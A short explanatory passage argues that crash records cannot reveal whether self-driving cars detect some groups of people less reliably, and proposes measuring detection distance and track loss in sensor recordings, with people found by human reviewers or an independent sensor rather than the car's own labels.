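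A list of crashes could not show whether cars detect some groups of people less reliably, even if it recorded everyone's clothing, because it would omit the people whom the cars passed safely. Fleet operators could provide better evidence by searching their sensor recordings for people in reflective clothing, people in wheelchairs and people lying down, then measuring how far away the car first detected each person and whether it later lost track of them. Human reviewers or an independent sensor would need to find these people, because a search based on the car's own labels would leave out anyone the car never detected.
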